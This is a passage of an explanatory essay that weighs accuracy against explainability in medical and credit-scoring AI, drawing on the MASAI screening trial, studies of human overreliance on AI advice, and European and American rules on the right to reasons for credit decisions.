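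Sensitivity is the share of all known cancers that screening caught. The rates imply about 82 interval cancers with AI and 93 without, which gives:

- with AI: 338 / (338 + 82) = 80.5%
- without AI: 262 / (262 + 93) = 73.8%

This improvement comes mostly from the 76 additional cancers that screening found, and much less from the drop of about 11 in cancers that appeared later. Doctors would probably have found some of the additional cancers at the next screening, when they might have been harder to treat. Others might never have caused symptoms or harm. These results cannot show how many cancers belong to each group, and they do not include deaths.

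### What randomisation can establish

Women were assigned to AI-supported screening at random, so the two groups should have been alike in age, breast density and everything else, including things nobody recorded. Any difference in results too large to be luck must therefore come from how the radiologists read the scans. This reasoning requires no knowledge of how the program works, so the trial fully replaces an explanation when the question is whether AI-supported screening finds more cancers among women like these.

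However, the trial tested a procedure that included people. The radiologists recalled only 38.9% of the women whose scans had the extra flag, despite the instruction to recall them unless the finding was obviously false. The low number of false alarms therefore depended on their willingness to overrule the program. Tired or inexperienced radiologists might defer to it more often, a form of overreliance studied in separate experiments. Blackman and Veerapen (2025) reviewed the arguments about explainability in *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*. They found a compelling case against opaque algorithms that act on their own, but not against every medical AI system that lacks explainability.

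The trial also does not show how the program would perform elsewhere. It took place within one Swedish programme, used one make of scanner and did not record ethnicity. The manufacturer had set the scores so that about a tenth of scans would fall into each of the ten groups, but only 7.2% of the Swedish scans scored 10. This did no visible harm in Sweden, but in another country the same cut-off might send many more or many fewer women's scans to a second reader.

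The software also changes. MASAI used version 1.7, and its main result appeared in January 2026, almost five years after the first woman took part. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compares that version with version 2.1 on past scans. The newer version gave the top score to 93.5% of the cancers that screening had caught, up from 87.1%, but the share of interval cancers given that score stayed at about 45%. So the update helped most with cancers that human readers were already finding, and a hospital that installs it cannot assume it will get the same results as the trial.

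Evidence from elsewhere is growing. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a position paper by an expert panel, cites two studies without random assignment in which detection rose by 17% and 18%. O'Hare, in *New research conducted using Google AI can match or exceed radiologists*, describes research on 175,000 women in Britain's National Health Service (NHS), in which a different company's AI found more cancers and raised fewer false alarms than human readers.

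The newest national trial, EDITH (Early Detection using Information Technology in Health), began in Cambridgeshire on 23 November 2026. Zhang (2026), in *英国启动大规模AI辅助乳腺癌筛查试验*, reports that it will include nearly 700,000 women at 30 sites, and that the NHS will change its procedure only if AI-supported reading proves as safe and effective as the present one. ISRCTN's *Artificial intelligence to help healthcare professionals detect cancer in the UK breast* (2025), the trial's entry in a public registry, sets out three ways of reading a scan. Chance decides which of them a clinic uses on a given day:

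1. Two people read the scan, as they do now.
2. One person reads it, and AI then looks for cancers that the person may have missed.
3. AI goes first and sorts the scans between one reader and two, much as in MASAI.

The researchers will assign each centre one AI product, chosen at random from several. Near the end of the trial, they will run all the products on the same stored images and compare their accuracy by make of scanner and by women's age, ethnicity, breast density and income group. They also plan to develop a way to monitor the software after a national rollout. EDITH could therefore answer several questions that MASAI left open, although recruitment will run until late 2028 and figures on interval cancers will take longer. According to the University of Warwick's *EDITH Participant Information Sheet* (2026), women will not know how their scan was read, but can ask their screening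 centre not to use AI.

### London's case for accuracy

The MASAI trial tested software much as medical researchers test a new drug. Alex John London defends this approach in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019). His opponents hold that accuracy is not enough for trust, and that a system must also justify its recommendations by the principles of the field. That requires a model of what causes what in the body, which medicine often lacks. Doctors prescribed aspirin as a painkiller for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and they are still unsure why lithium steadies moods in bipolar disorder. They were entitled to use both drugs because patients got better.

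Persuasive explanations in medicine have also been wrong. In the 1980s, many doctors gave heart-attack survivors drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats, on the reasonable theory that such heartbeats led to sudden death. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial then compared two of these drugs with a placebo, and patients who took the drugs were more than twice as likely to die.

London concludes that a preference for explainable systems over more accurate ones can harm patients. MASAI suggests how large the harm might be. If its detection rates held elsewhere, a health service that refused to use the program until someone explained it would find about 140 fewer cancers for every 100,000 women it screened. London would still restrict each system to the tasks for which someone has tested it.

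Thomas Grote, in *The Allure of Simplicity*, calls this a consistency argument, because it applies the same standard of evidence to AI models as to other medical interventions. Other philosophers have turned London's charge against him, arguing that patients benefit only through what doctors do with an output, so a less accurate system that doctors understand and use well may save more lives than a more accurate one that they ignore or misread. This is a good objection to choosing software by its accuracy on stored images, but it is weaker against MASAI, which measured what radiologists and software achieved together.

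The comparison with drugs has another weakness. Aspirin is the same molecule in every hospital, but a neural network relies on whatever patterns separated sick patients from healthy ones in its training images. Some of those patterns may exist in only one hospital, so the network's accuracy may depend on details such as who made the X-ray machine.

### Shortcuts and a sepsis alarm

This has happened with chest X-rays. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained neural networks to detect pneumonia in images from two American hospital systems. About 34% of the images from one showed pneumonia, compared with about 1% of those from the other. The networks learned to tell almost perfectly which hospital an image came from, partly from the metal markers that technicians place beside the patient. This was a useful shortcut, because ranking the images by hospital alone gives an AUC of 0.861. A network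 trained on both sources scored 0.931 on new images from the same two hospitals, but only 0.815 on images from a third.

Something similar happened during the COVID-19 pandemic. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2021) found that networks which seemed excellent at detecting the disease did much worse on images from other hospitals. Using explanation methods, they traced part of the problem to text at the edges of the images and to the way patients were positioned. Testing at an outside hospital was enough to show that the models were unfit for use there. The explanations showed what had gone wrong, which the developers needed to know to repair the models.

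Hospitals sometimes adopted models before outsiders had tested them. Hundreds used a model sold by Epic, a large American supplier of medical-records software, that warns doctors of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The company had reported an AUC between 0.76 and 0.83, but Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) obtained 0.63 when they checked the model against 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. At the usual setting, it raised an alert in 18% of all stays and still missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis.

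This model was a form of logistic regression, the readable kind that the pneumonia team had chosen, but Epic kept the details to itself. The news site STAT later reported that one of the model's inputs was whether a doctor had already ordered antibiotics. An alert based on that input may come after the doctor has begun to suspect an infection. A physician who saw the list of inputs might well have objected, so publishing the formula could have exposed part of the problem. An independent trial would also have exposed it, but the hospitals had neither the formula nor a trial. The case therefore counts more against buying software on the seller's word than against the reliability view.

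### Which record counts as evidence of reliability?

Computational reliabilism tries to say what a good record consists of. Juan Durán and Karin Jongsma apply it to medicine in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?* (2021). On this theory, people are justified in believing a system's output if they have evidence that it comes from a reliable process, meaning one that gives correct results most of the time. Durán and Jongsma list four kinds of evidence:

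- Verification and validation. Developers check that the program computes what they intended, and that its outputs match the world. In MASAI, laboratory examination of tissue showed which recalled women had cancer.
- Robustness analysis. Researchers find out whether the results hold when the inputs or assumptions change. MASAI, with one make of scanner, offers little of this.
- A history of successful and unsuccessful uses. The British and German experience with screening software belongs here, as do the failures of Epic's alarm.
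- Expert knowledge. Specialists judge whether the results make sense in the light of what they already know, as a radiologist does when dismissing a mark on the image.

This list is useful to a hospital considering buying software, but it does not settle how much evidence is enough. It also has a problem found in older theories of knowledge based on reliability, which philosophers call the generality problem. Any output can be attributed to many processes, some described more narrowly than others. A score for a woman in Leeds comes from version 2.1 of Transpara on a particular scanner, but also from Transpara in general and from screening software as a whole. Each has a different record, and the theory provides no rule for choosing which one counts. Under a narrow description, every update starts with no record, while under a broad one, a new product can be credited with the record of other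 products. An explanation could help, because someone who knew what the model relied on could judge whether a change of scanner was likely to matter.

Durán and Jongsma also separate belief from action. A reliable process may justify a doctor's belief that a scan shows cancer, but whether to operate also depends on other things, including what the patient wants.

### The standard for doctors

Radiologists can't fully explain their own judgements either. John Zerilli and colleagues (2019) argue that regulators risk holding algorithms to a higher standard than people. When a person gives reasons for a decision, nobody asks what their neurons were doing, and Zerilli and colleagues see no need to ask for the equivalent from an algorithm. Mario Günther and Atoosa Kasirzadeh reply that a higher standard is sometimes appropriate.

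Ross (2022), in *AI and the expert*, thinks both sides have chosen the wrong comparison. People expect an ordinary person, but not a specialist, to give reasons that others can follow. Someone who leaves home because a meteorologist forecasts a hurricane acts responsibly without understanding the forecast, and a patient would need something like a medical education to follow a doctor's full reasoning. Ross argues that transparency matters mainly as a sign that a system deserves trust. If people can establish that it deserves trust in another way, they may use an opaque system even when a lot is at stake.

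The analogy works well for the woman being screened, who could not have followed the radiologists' reasoning before AI arrived, but less well for the radiologists. They can question a colleague, and in a consensus meeting one doctor can change another's mind by pointing out that a suspicious shadow is only overlapping tissue. A risk score of 9 comes with no such argument. A trainee who hears why an experienced reader was worried can also learn to recognise the same feature in later patients, which is not possible from a score alone. If software takes over many of the second readings, radiologists may have fewer chances to learn from each other.

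Radiologists can still learn from results. Hernström and colleagues suggest that the MASAI radiologists came to trust the program more as they saw the results of further tests on the women they had recalled. This feedback comes quickly when a radiologist recalls a woman, but much later or not at all when the program gives a woman with cancer a low score and the only radiologist to read her mammogram sends her home.

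### Marks that show where but not why

In *The false hope of current approaches to explainability in health care* (2021), Marzyeh Ghassemi, Luke Oakden-Rayner and Andrew Beam warn against relying on post-hoc explanations. Developers could attach these to every output to try to close the gap between doctors and software. A common method for images is the heat map, which colours the regions that most influenced the output. If the map highlights part of a lung, the model may have responded to signs of pneumonia there, the outline of the heart, or a detail with no medical meaning, and the doctor can't tell which from the map. People tend to assume that the model used the same features they would have, so a map that covers the right area can make a wrong output more convincing.

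Ghassemi and colleagues conclude that present explanation methods cannot reassure a doctor about an individual patient, and that thorough testing, including tests on new populations, is a better safeguard. They still think explanations can help developers look for faults in a model as a whole, which is how DeGrave and colleagues used them. Like a heat map, the marks in MASAI show a location but not a reason. They are useful because a radiologist can judge the marked tissue directly, without having to believe that the program had a good reason for marking it.

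### The American rule on clinical software

United States law gives software makers a reason to offer explanations. Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, a program that advises health professionals is exempt from regulation as a medical device if it meets four conditions:

1. It does not analyse medical images, or signals from diagnostic tests and monitoring equipment.
2. It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's records or treatment guidelines.
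3. It supports a professional's decisions about preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease.
4. It enables the professional to review the basis for each recommendation independently, so that the professional need not rely primarily on the software.

Mammography software fails the first condition, however well its makers explain it, so they must give the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) evidence that it is safe and performs well. The FDA does not require that anyone can interpret the network. For many programs that work from patients' records, the last condition is decisive. In guidance from 2022, the FDA recommended that makers describe in plain language a program's purpose, its inputs, the logic of its algorithm, the data behind it and the results of clinical tests. A doctor can review all of this without examining the model's weights. The agency also treated alarms for emergencies such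 as sepsis as devices, partly because a doctor who must act at once has no time for such a review.

The FDA relaxed this guidance in January 2026. It had expected exempt software to offer a doctor several options. It now says it does not intend to enforce the device rules against a program that offers a single recommendation, if only one is clinically appropriate and the program meets the other conditions. The doctor must still be able to review the basis for the recommendation.

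The law thus accepts a doctor's review in place of the regulator's. This is sensible when the doctor can check the reasoning, for instance when a program applies a published guideline to a patient's test results. It is riskier when the stated basis is a post-hoc explanation that does not accurately reflect how the model reached its result. The doctor would then be reviewing the wrong reasons, and the explanation would have helped the product avoid the official review that might have revealed its errors.

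## Experiments on people who receive AI advice

The American exemption is based on the assumption that a doctor who can review the basis for a recommendation will notice when it is wrong. Researchers have tested similar assumptions by giving people advice from a system, some of it wrong, and counting how often they follow it. Users can follow wrong advice, which is called overreliance, or reject correct advice, which is called underreliance. An accurate system improves decisions only if its users mostly avoid both mistakes.

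### Recruiters with better and worse software

In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua (2022) hired 181 professional recruiters to judge 44 job applications each. He built the applications from an international survey that had tested adults' mathematics, so he knew the right answers. The recruiters chose whom to interview based only on mathematical ability. Some worked without help, and others received recommendations from a system that was right about 75% of the time, about 85% of the time, or always. He told those with a system how accurate it was but not how it worked. They practised with it on eight applications, with feedback, before judging the 32 that counted.

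| Recommendations | Correct decisions | Seconds per application |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72.3% | 20 |
| 75% accurate | 75.4% | 30 |
| 85% accurate | 74.4% | 19 |
| Always right | 84.8% | 19 |

The study is known for finding that recruiters did worse with the 85% system than with the 75% one. Dell'Acqua explains this with a model in which people check a recommendation only if checking is worth the effort. For example, if checking always reveals the right answer but takes effort equal to a fifth of the value of a correct decision, the 75% system's recommendations are worth checking and the 85% system's are not. A recruiter with the 75% system then checks everything and makes no mistakes, while one with the 85% system checks nothing and is wrong 15% of the time.

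The evidence that recruiters with the better AI made less effort is good, since those with the 75% system spent about eleven seconds longer on each application. The evidence that they made worse decisions is weak, because the gap of one percentage point could easily be chance (p = 0.52). It came close to the usual threshold for significance only when Dell'Acqua also counted how confident the recruiters were (p = 0.05 to 0.06). Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, points out that the instructions differed in more than the accuracy figure. They said the better system performed "very well" and the worse one "well", so we can't tell which difference mattered. Recruiters with high-quality AI made slightly more correct decisions than those with none, although Ethan Mollick, in an account of the study published by Big Think, says they did worse.

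The last row of the table is more surprising. The recruiters were told that this system was right more than 99% of the time, and it in fact made no mistakes, but they still wrongly rejected about 15% of its recommendations.

### How a team can score below its own software

Recruiters with the 85% system scored about ten points lower than they would have if they had accepted all its recommendations. To improve on such a system's results, a person must follow its recommendations when they are correct and override them when they are not (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2025). Studies have found that people often cannot do this.

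Suppose that Anna, an invented recruiter, is right 72% of the time on her own, and her software is right 85% of the time. She has 100 yes-or-no decisions to make, so the software gives her 85 correct recommendations and 15 wrong ones. If she overrides a share *c* of the correct recommendations and a share *w* of the wrong ones, her score is:

correct decisions = 85 × (1 − c) + 15 × w

| What Anna does | Correct advice overridden (c) | Wrong advice overridden (w) | Correct decisions |
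|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 0% | 0% | 85 |
| Overrides rarely and well | 5% | 50% | 88.25 |
| Overrides a little more | 10% | 50% | 84 |
| Overrides often | 20% | 50% | 75.5 |
| Overrides often, but catches every error | 20% | 100% | 83 |
| Ignores the software | 28% | 72% | 72 |

The last row assumes that the software's mistakes are no harder for Anna than other cases. Her team beats the software only if 15w is greater than 85c, so she must be almost six times as likely to override advice when it is wrong as when it is correct. If she rejects a fifth of the correct advice, she cannot reach 85 even by catching every error.

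As AI advice becomes more accurate, the person checking it has a harder job. If the advice is right 95% of the time, she can improve on it only by overriding wrong advice at more than nineteen times the rate at which she overrides correct advice. She would also find few errors, which gives her little reason to stay attentive. Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* warns managers that keeping people vigilant costs more as error rates fall.

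This arithmetic counts all mistakes equally and treats the software's accuracy as fixed, so it may not be enough to justify removing Anna, the step Collins recommends for simple prediction tasks. Catching one disastrous error may outweigh making several unnecessary corrections. AI Frontiers' *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* similarly argues that an average improvement in tests can hide rare but severe failures.

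### Advice that people cannot judge

Schemmer and colleagues (2023) asked 199 people to decide whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. *Dissenting Explanations* (2023) cites an earlier experiment in which people scored at most 62% on this task on their own, while a simple program scored about 87%. In Schemmer's study, each participant judged 16 reviews, first alone and then again after seeing a program's advice, and earned a 12-cent bonus for each correct answer. Among those who received advice without explanations, accuracy was 55.5% before the advice and 53.9% after it.

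*Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability* (Buijsman, 2026) presents this as an accurate system that failed to help its users. The program was right on 86% of reviews in general, but the researchers had selected the reviews in the experiment so that its advice was right only half the time. The result is therefore better evidence that participants could not tell good advice from bad, and it cannot show that they failed to use good advice. Participants who started with the right answer kept it 72% of the time after receiving wrong advice, and those who started with the wrong answer kept it 70% of the time after receiving correct advice.

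Telling people how accurate a system is may not help much either. Buijsman cites an experiment by Yin and colleagues (2019) in which people agreed with a model 81% of the time when told it was 95% accurate, and 75% of the time when told it was 60% accurate. They adjusted somewhat more after seeing the model's results for themselves.

Overreliance on AI can make people perform worse than they would alone. Mollick describes a business problem with misleading data that consultants solved 84% of the time without AI but only 60% to 70% of the time with GPT-4, a 2023 language model that is now several generations old. The same model helped consultants a great deal in developing new products, a task it was good at. According to Buijsman, a short training session on using GPT-4 made the consultants' answers to the business problem worse, perhaps because they copied its output more readily.

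### Explanations that changed little

Half of Schemmer's participants also received an explanation, which highlighted the words that had most influenced the program's output. These participants switched from a wrong answer to correct advice 39% of the time, compared with 30% for the others, a difference at the edge of statistical significance. They were no better at resisting wrong advice, so the highlighting seems to have reduced only underreliance. Their final score was still only 56.3%.

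Other experiments have found little benefit from explanations. *Does More Advice Help?* (2024) cites a meta-analysis, a study that pools the results of earlier ones, which found no significant difference in people's performance with and without explanations. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) returns to the earlier hotel-review experiment and separates two sources of loss: relying on a system too much or too little overall, and relying on it in the wrong cases. Participants who saw a heat map of important words and participants who simply learned the model's accuracy lost about the same amount from relying on it too much or too little. Those who knew the accuracy lost less from relying on it in the wrong cases, presumably because the heat map didn't show how often the model was right.

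*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) suggests that explanations often fail because people rarely think through each recommendation and its explanation, and instead form a general rule about when to follow the system. The paper's remedy is to force people to think, for example by making them wait before seeing the system's explanation. This reduced overreliance but also made people reject more correct advice. People performed best with the versions they liked and trusted least. *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think*, in Communications of the ACM, reports that the benefit was greatest for those who already enjoyed demanding thought. The approach may therefore be least effective for the people who most need it.

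### Mazes and cheaper checking

In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023) propose instead that people weigh the effort of checking advice against the benefit of being right. An explanation should then reduce overreliance only if it makes checking much easier than doing the task alone. In many earlier experiments, reading the explanation took about as much effort as solving the problem.

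The researchers tested this in five studies with a total of 731 people. Participants had to say which of four exits led out of a maze, with advice that was right 80% of the time. Some also saw an explanation, which was a highlighted path from the start to the suggested exit. When the advice was wrong, the path went through a wall. The mazes came in three sizes, from 10 × 10 to 50 × 50 squares.

In small and medium mazes, the highlighted path made no clear difference to overreliance. In the largest mazes, it reduced overreliance, as the theory had predicted, because following a coloured line was far easier than searching for a way out. Written directions for the same path, such as "left, left, up, right, down", did not reduce overreliance compared with giving no explanation.

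In a small follow-up, the path turned blue after it crossed a wall, and none of the 15 participants who saw this version accepted a wrong answer. People also overrelied on the AI less when each correct answer earned them 50 cents than when it earned them one cent. Another study measured how much participants valued explanations by letting them give up part of their reward to receive one. Out of a possible 100 credits, they gave up about 19 more for a highlighted path than for a written explanation.

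de Jong, Paananen and Tag (2025) also reduced overreliance, but by giving people less. In *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making*, they asked 264 people to find the shortest path through a network and 210 people to correct spelling and grammar. Each suggested solution came with a full explanation, a partial one or none. The partial explanations reduced overreliance on wrong suggestions, with effects that varied with the difficulty of the task and people's taste for effortful thinking. Buijsman groups this study with the mazes as a case of explanations that made checking easier. It fits the idea of forced thinking at least as well, since a partial explanation leaves some of the work to the user.

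### When accuracy falls later

A system can also become less accurate after its users have learned to trust it, for example when a hospital installs it on a different scanner. Nicolas Spatola (2024), as described by Buijsman, studied this with reasoning puzzles. A chatbot gave some participants only answers and gave others explanations as well. Those who saw only answers relied on it more. When the chatbot began to make more mistakes, they relied on it as much as before, and the people who had relied on it most while it was accurate did worst overall.

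This is some of the better evidence for explanations, because it shows a drawback that a test at the time of purchase would miss. But it doesn't establish how the explanations helped. They may have let people check the steps of a solution, or simply made them spend longer on each puzzle. A later essay, *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even with Humans in the Loop* (Spatola, 2026), argues that explanations help only under specific conditions, especially when using an explanation is easier than doing the task unaided and users have a reason to look closely.

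### Persuasive language models

Language models can produce a fluent explanation for almost any answer, including a wrong one. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) asked people to think aloud while using a model's answers, then ran a large experiment with a plan published in advance. Explanations made people more likely to accept both correct and incorrect answers. People relied less on incorrect answers when the model supplied sources or when its explanation contradicted itself. Readers can check sources, and they can notice a contradiction without knowing the subject.

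*When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, an experiment from November 2026, found a small benefit from explanations in ordinary language. They raised the share of cases in which people relied on advice appropriately by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But people overrode wrong advice only 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% of the time with them, a difference that could be due to chance.

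Warnings have similar limits. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) summarises a test of three methods on 400 people, who solved logic problems and estimated quantities from pictures. The methods were a permanent disclaimer, highlights on the model's most uncertain words, and answers that were implied but not stated. Each reduced overreliance in at least some settings, but they generally did not help people distinguish good advice from bad. In some conditions, people became more confident after wrongly relying on the model or wrongly ignoring it.

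*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) found that people who used a model's explanations tended to rely more on the system, while those who used the underlying evidence tended to rely on it less. These are only correlations, and people who already distrusted the system may have been more inclined to look at the evidence.

### Buijsman's case for explanations

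London's defence of opaque medical systems rests on outcomes: if a system is more accurate, patients do better. Buijsman accepts that standard for the sake of argument and says that it often favours explanations. In high-stakes work, a system rarely acts alone. Its output passes through a person, who may overrely or underrely on it, and then through procedures for finding and correcting mistakes. The accuracy of the software is therefore a poor guide to the quality of the final decisions. Explanations could improve these in two ways:

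- They could help users decide when to follow the system. A person who saw that it relied on sensible features would have a reason to accept its advice, and one who saw a spurious pattern would have a reason to reject it.
- They could help people correct mistakes later. Someone who accepts the facts behind a decision but disputes the reasoning needs to know what the reasoning was. Engineers who know why a system failed may also be able to prevent the next failure.

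Buijsman knows that most experiments have not found the first benefit. He replies that their explanations did not produce understanding, since people who saw them were usually no better at predicting what the system would do next. If so, the experiments are weak evidence about the effect of real understanding. This defence is fair, but it leaves the claim with little support, because experiments with failed explanations don't show that an explanation people understood would bring the benefit.

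He is also cautious about the second benefit. When Tesla's driving software mistook the full moon for an orange traffic light, people could guess why from the moon's colour and shape. Subtler errors are harder to diagnose from outputs alone. But even engineers who find the cause have few ways to change a neural network besides retraining it, and targeted changes to its internal numbers can have unintended effects.

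### Understanding the system or checking the answer

The experiments in which explanations reduced overreliance are clearer evidence for making answers easy to check than for explaining them. The maze studies had no trained model to understand, because the researchers had prepared the suggestions and paths themselves. A participant who saw a path cross a wall knew that the answer was wrong, whatever had produced it. Similarly, a reader can check a language model's claim against a cited source without learning how the model works. If the benefit had come from understanding, the written directions should have helped as much as the highlighted path, but they helped less.

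Schemmer's highlighted words are a partial exception. They made people somewhat more willing to accept correct advice about reviews they could not check, perhaps by teaching them something about what fake reviews look like, but they did not help people catch errors. None of these experiments gave people a complete and faithful account of what a large neural network had relied on, so they do not show how much such an account would help.

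Most of the participants were also lay people doing low-stakes tasks, often for less than an hour. De Jong (2026) notes in *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement* that researchers have tested methods of encouraging reflection mainly within single sessions. The radiologists in MASAI, by contrast, had twenty months to learn when to overrule their software.

Not every decision can be checked easily. Anyone can recognise a correct solution to a maze, but a recruiter cannot check on the spot whether an applicant will do the job well. An employer can still measure how well recruiters and software decide together, as Dell'Acqua did, and compare the result with how well each decides alone.

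### Giving the machine a different job

Buijsman concedes that if an opaque system still leads to better results than the alternatives despite these difficulties, outcomes give no reason to reject it. MASAI appears to be such a case, at least for finding cancers. Buijsman's argument is therefore a reason to test how people and machines perform together, not a general objection to opaque models.

He also has reasons that do not depend on outcomes, including fairness to the person judged, which matters most in decisions such as lending. To satisfy both kinds of reason, he proposes that organisations use opaque AI where a human can explain the final decision without referring to it. He gives three examples:

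- **Sepsis.** Instead of announcing that a patient has sepsis, a system suggests possible diagnoses and the tests that would best distinguish them. The doctor then explains the diagnosis by the test results.
- **Breast screening.** A radiologist and an AI system read each scan independently, and a woman goes for further tests if either finds something suspicious. The software does not influence the radiologist's reading, and the follow-up tests settle the diagnosis.
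- **Insurance.** Software pays claims that score above a threshold. An employee examines the rest without AI advice, so anyone whose claim fails can hear the reasons from the person who rejected it.

All three examples avoid asking a person to approve or reject a machine's decision, a role in which recruiters and hotel-review readers did badly. The insurance example works especially well because the software can approve claims but not reject them, and few people demand an explanation for a payment. The employee must not treat a referral as a sign of fraud, so the insurer presents referred claims as complicated cases that need human attention.

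The other two examples leave some decisions unexplained. A doctor can use test results to justify a diagnosis, but the software influenced which tests the patient had. A healthy woman whom only the AI flagged will learn that she does not have cancer, but nobody may be able to tell her why she was recalled.

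## Credit scoring: the legal right to reasons

American lenders have had to give reasons for refusing credit since the 1970s. In February 2025 the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) confirmed that people whom a company has scored automatically have a right to an explanation. We can use these laws to test two premises of the precondition claim, that people are not treated fairly without an explanation and that the law keeps out systems nobody can explain.

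### A phone contract for ten euros a month

The European case began when an Austrian mobile phone operator refused a €10-a-month contract to a woman whom the court papers call CK. The operator relied on an automated assessment by the credit-scoring company Dun & Bradstreet Austria, which rated her too great a risk. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, entitles people in her position to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The Austrian data protection authority ordered the company to provide it, but the company went to court, arguing that its method was a trade secret.

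According to the CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), an Austrian court ruled for CK in October 2019. The company had told her that it gave certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting", and the court found that nobody could work out from this how it had reached her score. The company disclosed nothing more. The city of Vienna, which had to enforce the ruling, decided that CK had already received enough, so she sued again. The judges in Vienna then noticed that the company's explanation appeared to be false, because the score it had shown CK suggested very good credit, while the operator had received a profile that treated her as unable to pay €10 a month.

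The judges appointed an expert, who concluded that the company had to disclose at least:

- the data about CK that it had used, such as her date of birth, address and sex
- the mathematical formula
- the value that the formula gave her for each factor
- the ranges within which different data receive the same value.

The expert also wanted a list of scores that the same formula had produced in the six months before and after, so that CK could check the company's account. The judges asked the CJEU whether the GDPR requires this much disclosure. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the CJEU had already held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the company that receives the score relies heavily on it.

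The CJEU found that CK had "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the scoring worked and of its result in her case. The company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied. *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the court's press release, adds that the person must be able to understand which data the company used and how. A complex model does not excuse a company from this duty. But the company need not hand over its whole algorithm, and a formula alone would not be enough, because most people could not follow it. The judges in Vienna might accept an explanation of how far different data would have changed CK's result.

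A company that claims information is a trade secret must give it to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs both sides' interests and decides how much the applicant may see. The CJEU held that the GDPR does not allow an Austrian law that, as a rule, denied access whenever it would compromise a trade secret.

CK's problem was secrecy, which Müller would call shallow opacity. Nothing in the judgment suggests that the company's staff could not follow the formula. The ruling is less helpful on how an applicant can tell a true explanation from a false one, the question that troubled the judges in Vienna. CK may see her own data and the profile the operator received, but she needs an authority or a judge to check the rest. She also waited more than five years after her first victory to learn what the company had to tell her, and the case then had to go back to Vienna for a decision.

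### The American notice

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 and Regulation B, which implements it, give American applicants less detail, but much sooner. A lender normally has 30 days to notify an applicant of its decision. If it refuses, it must state the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant how to request them. It cannot just write that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score. The official commentary on Regulation B requires the reasons to be factors the lender actually scored, and advises that listing more than four is unlikely to help. The lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so a notice can give "length of residence" without adding that the applicant moved too recently.

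The federal regulator, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), applied this duty to AI under the Biden administration. The CFPB (2022) confirmed that lenders must give specific reasons even when they use complex algorithms, and published its legal analysis as *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022–03* (2022). In a further circular, the CFPB (2023) said that lenders may not pick reasons from the agency's sample checklist that do not accurately describe the real ones.

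The CFPB withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance*. PYMNTS's *CFPB Halts Enforcement of 67 Guidance Documents Pending Review* quotes the agency's head, Russell Vought, as calling the withdrawal "not necessarily final", but the CFPB is not to enforce or rely on the documents in the meantime. The duty to give reasons comes from the Act and Regulation B, which contain no exception for complex models. A lender that sends vague reasons therefore still breaks the law, though it has less cause to fear the federal regulator. The consumer lawyers at NCLC (2025) explain how to keep using the withdrawn documents in lawsuits.

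### Article 86 of the AI Act

The EU's AI Act adds another right. Under the European Commission's *Article 86*, a person can ask whoever used a high-risk AI system for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in a decision and the decision's main elements. The right applies when the decision has legal or similarly significant effects and the person believes it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. Leaseurope's *New application dates high risk AI system rules* notes that systems that evaluate people's creditworthiness count as high-risk.

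Article 86 applies only where no other EU law provides the same right. *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a paper from the European consumer organisation BEUC, concludes that Article 86 does not apply where the GDPR right to an explanation is available. The GDPR right covers decisions based solely on automated processing, so Article 86 matters most when a bank employee makes the decision using a score.

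In practice, a credit applicant probably cannot rely on Article 86 of the AI Act until December 2027. Most of the Act became applicable on 2 August 2026, and the amendments that the European Union published in July 2026 do not list Article 86 among the provisions they postpone. But Article 86 covers only high-risk systems, and the amendments do postpone the rules that classify credit-scoring systems as high-risk. Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) gives the new date for these rules as 2 December 2027. The amendments also exempt systems already in use on that date unless their design later changes significantly, so an applicant whose lender keeps an old model may not be able to rely on Article 86 even then.

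### One refusal explained in two ways

The CJEU's suggestion about different data describes a counterfactual explanation, which gives the smallest change in the data that would have reversed the result. An American notice is closer to a feature-attribution explanation, which assigns each fact used a share of the result. The two kinds of explanation can lead an applicant to take different steps.

Suppose that a lender uses this invented formula, with monthly income and debts in thousands of euros, and lends to anyone who scores at least 50:

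score = 30 + 20 × income − 3 × debts − 12 × missed payments + 2 × years at address

Marta, an invented applicant, earns €2,400 a month and owes €6,000. She has missed two payments in the past two years and moved to her present address a year ago. Her score is 30 + 48 − 18 − 24 + 2 = 38, so the lender refuses her. She needs 12 more points, and any one of these changes would have supplied them:

- debts of €2,000 instead of €6,000
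- one missed payment instead of two
- €600 more income a month
- seven years at her address instead of one.

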